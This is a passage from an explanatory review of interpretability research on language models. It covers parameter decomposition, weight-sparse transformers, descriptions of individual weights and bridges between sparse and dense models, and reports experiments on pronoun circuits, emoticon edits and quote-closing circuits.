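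The decomposition did not show feature splitting. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available parts from half to four times the original number, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (by a different count from the one above). In transcoders trained on the same model, the number of entries in use grew roughly in proportion to dictionary size. To test how consistent the parts are, the researchers gave a language model several texts in which a part mattered and one in which it did not, and asked it to pick the odd one out. It did about as well with the parts as with transcoder entries, once the researchers ignored parts of very low importance.

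The parts also span multiple attention heads. One pair, active at almost every position, makes the model attend to recent words. Ablating one part of this pair reduced this attention in several heads at once, which is another reason for caution about studies that count shared heads.

### A pronoun that needs 150 parts

Given "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the smallest set of parts that explains this prediction. When the set only had to produce "her" by itself, they found six parts in two pathways. In one pathway, the information that a princess is female moves from "princess" to "lost". The other responds to the verb "lost" and makes a pronoun more likely. With these six parts alone, the probability of "her" rose to 0.895.

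This explanation is incomplete. When an adversary chose which of the other parts to leave on, the probability fell below 0.0005. A set of 150 parts withstood such interference better, but the probability still fell to 0.443. The six parts are enough to produce the answer, but they don't suppress the pathways that favour other words. Deleting those pathways made the task easier, which also explains why the six parts did better than the whole model.

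The corresponding circuit for "The prince lost" had 160 parts and shared 95 of them with the first, including the pathway that responds to the verb. With six parts from the prince's circuit, the model predicted "his" even for the princess. The researchers infer that the male pronoun is probably the default. In code, this would be:

```
pronoun = "his"
if owner_is_female: pronoun = "her"
```

These two lines describe the main pathways well, but they leave out what most of the 150 parts do. The circuit diagram shows how strongly one part influences another on a particular prompt, but it does not supply this missing detail, and nobody could calculate the model's output from it alone.

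### Changing an instruction by hand

Each part has a reading direction and a writing direction, so a person can edit one without changing the other. Bushnaq and colleagues chose a part that is active on the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but not on ordinary colons. They edited its writing direction to strongly favour the letter "o", and the model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

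The researchers compared this edit with low-rank adaptation, which trains a small correction to the weights. A correction trained on ten examples disturbed nearby text less than the hand edit did, but disturbed other text more. A correction trained on 947 examples disturbed both less. The researchers had chosen emoticons because a few parts of the model seemed to handle nothing else. The experiment shows that a person can sometimes predict the effect of changing one part, but not that editing by hand is generally the best way to change a model.

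The main technical limit is that the decomposition withstands only a moderately strong adversary. When an adversary took 20 steps to find a harmful setting, the model's predictions differed from the original by 0.83. The difference rose to 3.8 after 80 steps and 40 after 320. The researchers don't think complete robustness is desirable, because an adversary with enough freedom can exploit tiny random effects in parts that hardly matter. But they have no rule for how much robustness is enough.

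In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that when they replaced a single matrix in larger models, the original version of Bushnaq and colleagues' method did not reproduce the models' behaviour closely enough for a fair comparison of circuits. Their own method approximates a matrix as the product of two matrices that are mostly zeros. It matched the accuracy of transcoders and other alternatives with less than 1% of the data, and usually gave circuits with fewer connections. However, they tested circuits by replacing the activations of unselected parts with averages and did not use an adversary, so their circuits could be incomplete in the same way as the six parts for "her".

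Parameter decomposition gives a reader something closer to instructions than a dictionary of features does. The parts' names are descriptions added afterwards, often by a language model, and Bushnaq and colleagues found several that left out some of what a part does. Together the parts almost reproduce the model, but listing them doesn't explain how they interact inside the MLPs. Adversarial tests cover only the inputs and settings that researchers try, so they don't prove anything about all inputs.

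The method is also relevant to Olah's ranking of features above modules. Bushnaq and colleagues assume that networks are modular, meaning that distinct parts do different things on different inputs, and say that otherwise no one could divide a network into functional units. But the parts they describe are single reading and writing operations, much smaller than what a programmer would call a module. At this scale, the two views are close, because a weight that connects two understandable features is itself a small separable part.

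### Training a network with mostly zero weights

The third approach makes a network sparse during training, rather than untangling it afterward. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept, until only about one in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has only a few input and output connections, which makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

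To test whether this makes models easier to understand, the researchers wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that still performed well when the rest of the network's activations were fixed at their averages. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with a similar training loss. Disabling only the circuit severely harmed performance, so the model needed it.

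One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The whole circuit has nine connections. Near the start of the network, one neuron detects quotation marks of either kind. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string. A positive value favours a double mark and a negative value a single one. In RASP, the central steps would be:

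```
opening = select(is_quote, True, ==)
kind    = aggregate(opening, quote_type)
```

The four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses nine of them. The components may therefore take part in other tasks, and some of the circuit's neurons respond to other things in ordinary code.

A second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. One attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, and another detects whether the average is high enough for a nested list. Two opening brackets among 40 tokens give the same average as one among 20, so the model should mistake a long nested list for a flat one. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment should make it treat a flat list as nested. Gao and colleagues tried both, and the complete model made the predicted mistakes. Dense models of similar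 ability also made mistakes on long lists.

These predictions are better evidence than the circuits' small size. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, replicated the main results of Gao and colleagues but presented evidence that the circuits do not match what the models compute. This can happen because a circuit may work well only when its competitors are missing, as the six-part circuit for "her" shows. Bushnaq and colleagues think the problem probably affects any search for circuits that does not use an adversary. Gao and colleagues agree that their test is imperfect and that full confidence would require a stricter one.

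A weight-sparse model is easier to read, but it also needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as a dense model of similar ability. For a model of fixed size, fewer nonzero weights make the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both, but the researchers had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing readability. In an online comment, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a member of the team calls the need to train a special model a drawback that they accept because it makes the circuits so clean.

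### Describing one weight at a time

Weight-sparse models make it possible to test Olah's suggestion that people could read individual weights. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, set one weight at a time to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote short Python functions to describe those places. For one weight, the best function was:

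```
def condition(tokens, pos):
    return tokens[pos].strip() in ['import', 'from']
```

To test a function, the researchers switched the weight back on only where the function returned true, and then only where it returned false. Suppose the model's loss is 2.00 normally and 2.10 without the weight. If restoring the weight where the function is true lowers the loss to 2.01, the function accounts for 90% of the weight's effect. If restoring it where the function is false lowers the loss only to 2.09, those positions account for 10%. The score is the smaller of 0.9 and 1 − 0.1, which is 0.9 here. A weight counted as interpretable if its function scored at least 0.75 and was true at no more than half of all positions, a limit that excludes functions that are true almost everywhere.

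In the strictest version of the test, the score also had to hold up on ten new samples of text. The table shows how many of the sampled nonzero weights passed.

| Model | Weights with a reliable description |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 0.4% |

The paper's abstract gives a higher range for sparse models, 12% to 31%. The choice of language model changed the rates by up to about 30 percentage points but did not change the order of the four models. The contrast between sparse and dense models is therefore more reliable than any single percentage.

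A description of a single weight can also be more precise than a description of the neuron it feeds. One neuron in Gao and colleagues' model seemed to simply detect numbers. Its nine incoming weights had different conditions, such as the number having one, two or three digits.

These functions are like code comments that state when an instruction matters but not what it does. Even in the best model, most nonzero weights have no function that reliably predicts when they matter. Some of these weights may have a role that the functions cannot easily express, because the functions mostly test one token and its neighbours, not whether the text is inside an open string or refers to a person. The new samples came from the same kind of text as the old ones, so the results may not hold for other kinds.

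### From sparse models to dense ones

A readable model would be more useful if researchers could also use it to explain an ordinary one. Gao and colleagues tried to make this possible by training a sparse model, which is easier to read, alongside an existing dense model. At each stage, a pair of maps called a bridge translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and back. Training requires that a computation can begin in one model, cross a bridge and continue in the other with nearly the same result.

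In one test, a four-layer dense model was about to close a string that had opened with a double quotation mark. The researchers changed the sparse model's value for the quotation mark from double to single and sent the change across the bridge. The dense model's probability of a single mark rose steeply. In the other test, they changed a value that indicates whether a line of code should end in a colon. The dense model's prediction changed in the expected direction, but less strongly.

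The bridge let the researchers find a variable in a readable model and adjust its counterpart in a dense one. This doesn't yet explain how the dense model works, because its weights might produce the same value differently, and the researchers tested only two variables.

### The distance to the largest models

The methods that give the most detailed account of a model's weights have so far worked only on small models. Researchers have used dictionaries on GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, but dictionaries have the faults described above. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed 67 million parameters. GPT-3, released in 2020, has 175 billion, about 2,600 times as many. Yan and colleagues worked on Qwen3.5-27B, which has 27 billion parameters, but replaced only one of its matrices. The largest model in which they replaced all the attention and MLP matrices was GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters.

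Gao and colleagues do not expect weight-sparse training to approach the efficiency of dense training, so they rule out using it to build readable versions of the most capable models or to explain such a model completely. They hope instead to produce a series of readable models up to the ability of GPT-3 and look for patterns that also occur in larger ones. They could also build a bridge for a single important behaviour, such as deception or the refusal of harmful requests. They accept that more capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that have no simple description, and that much of the network would then remain unreadable even with better tools.
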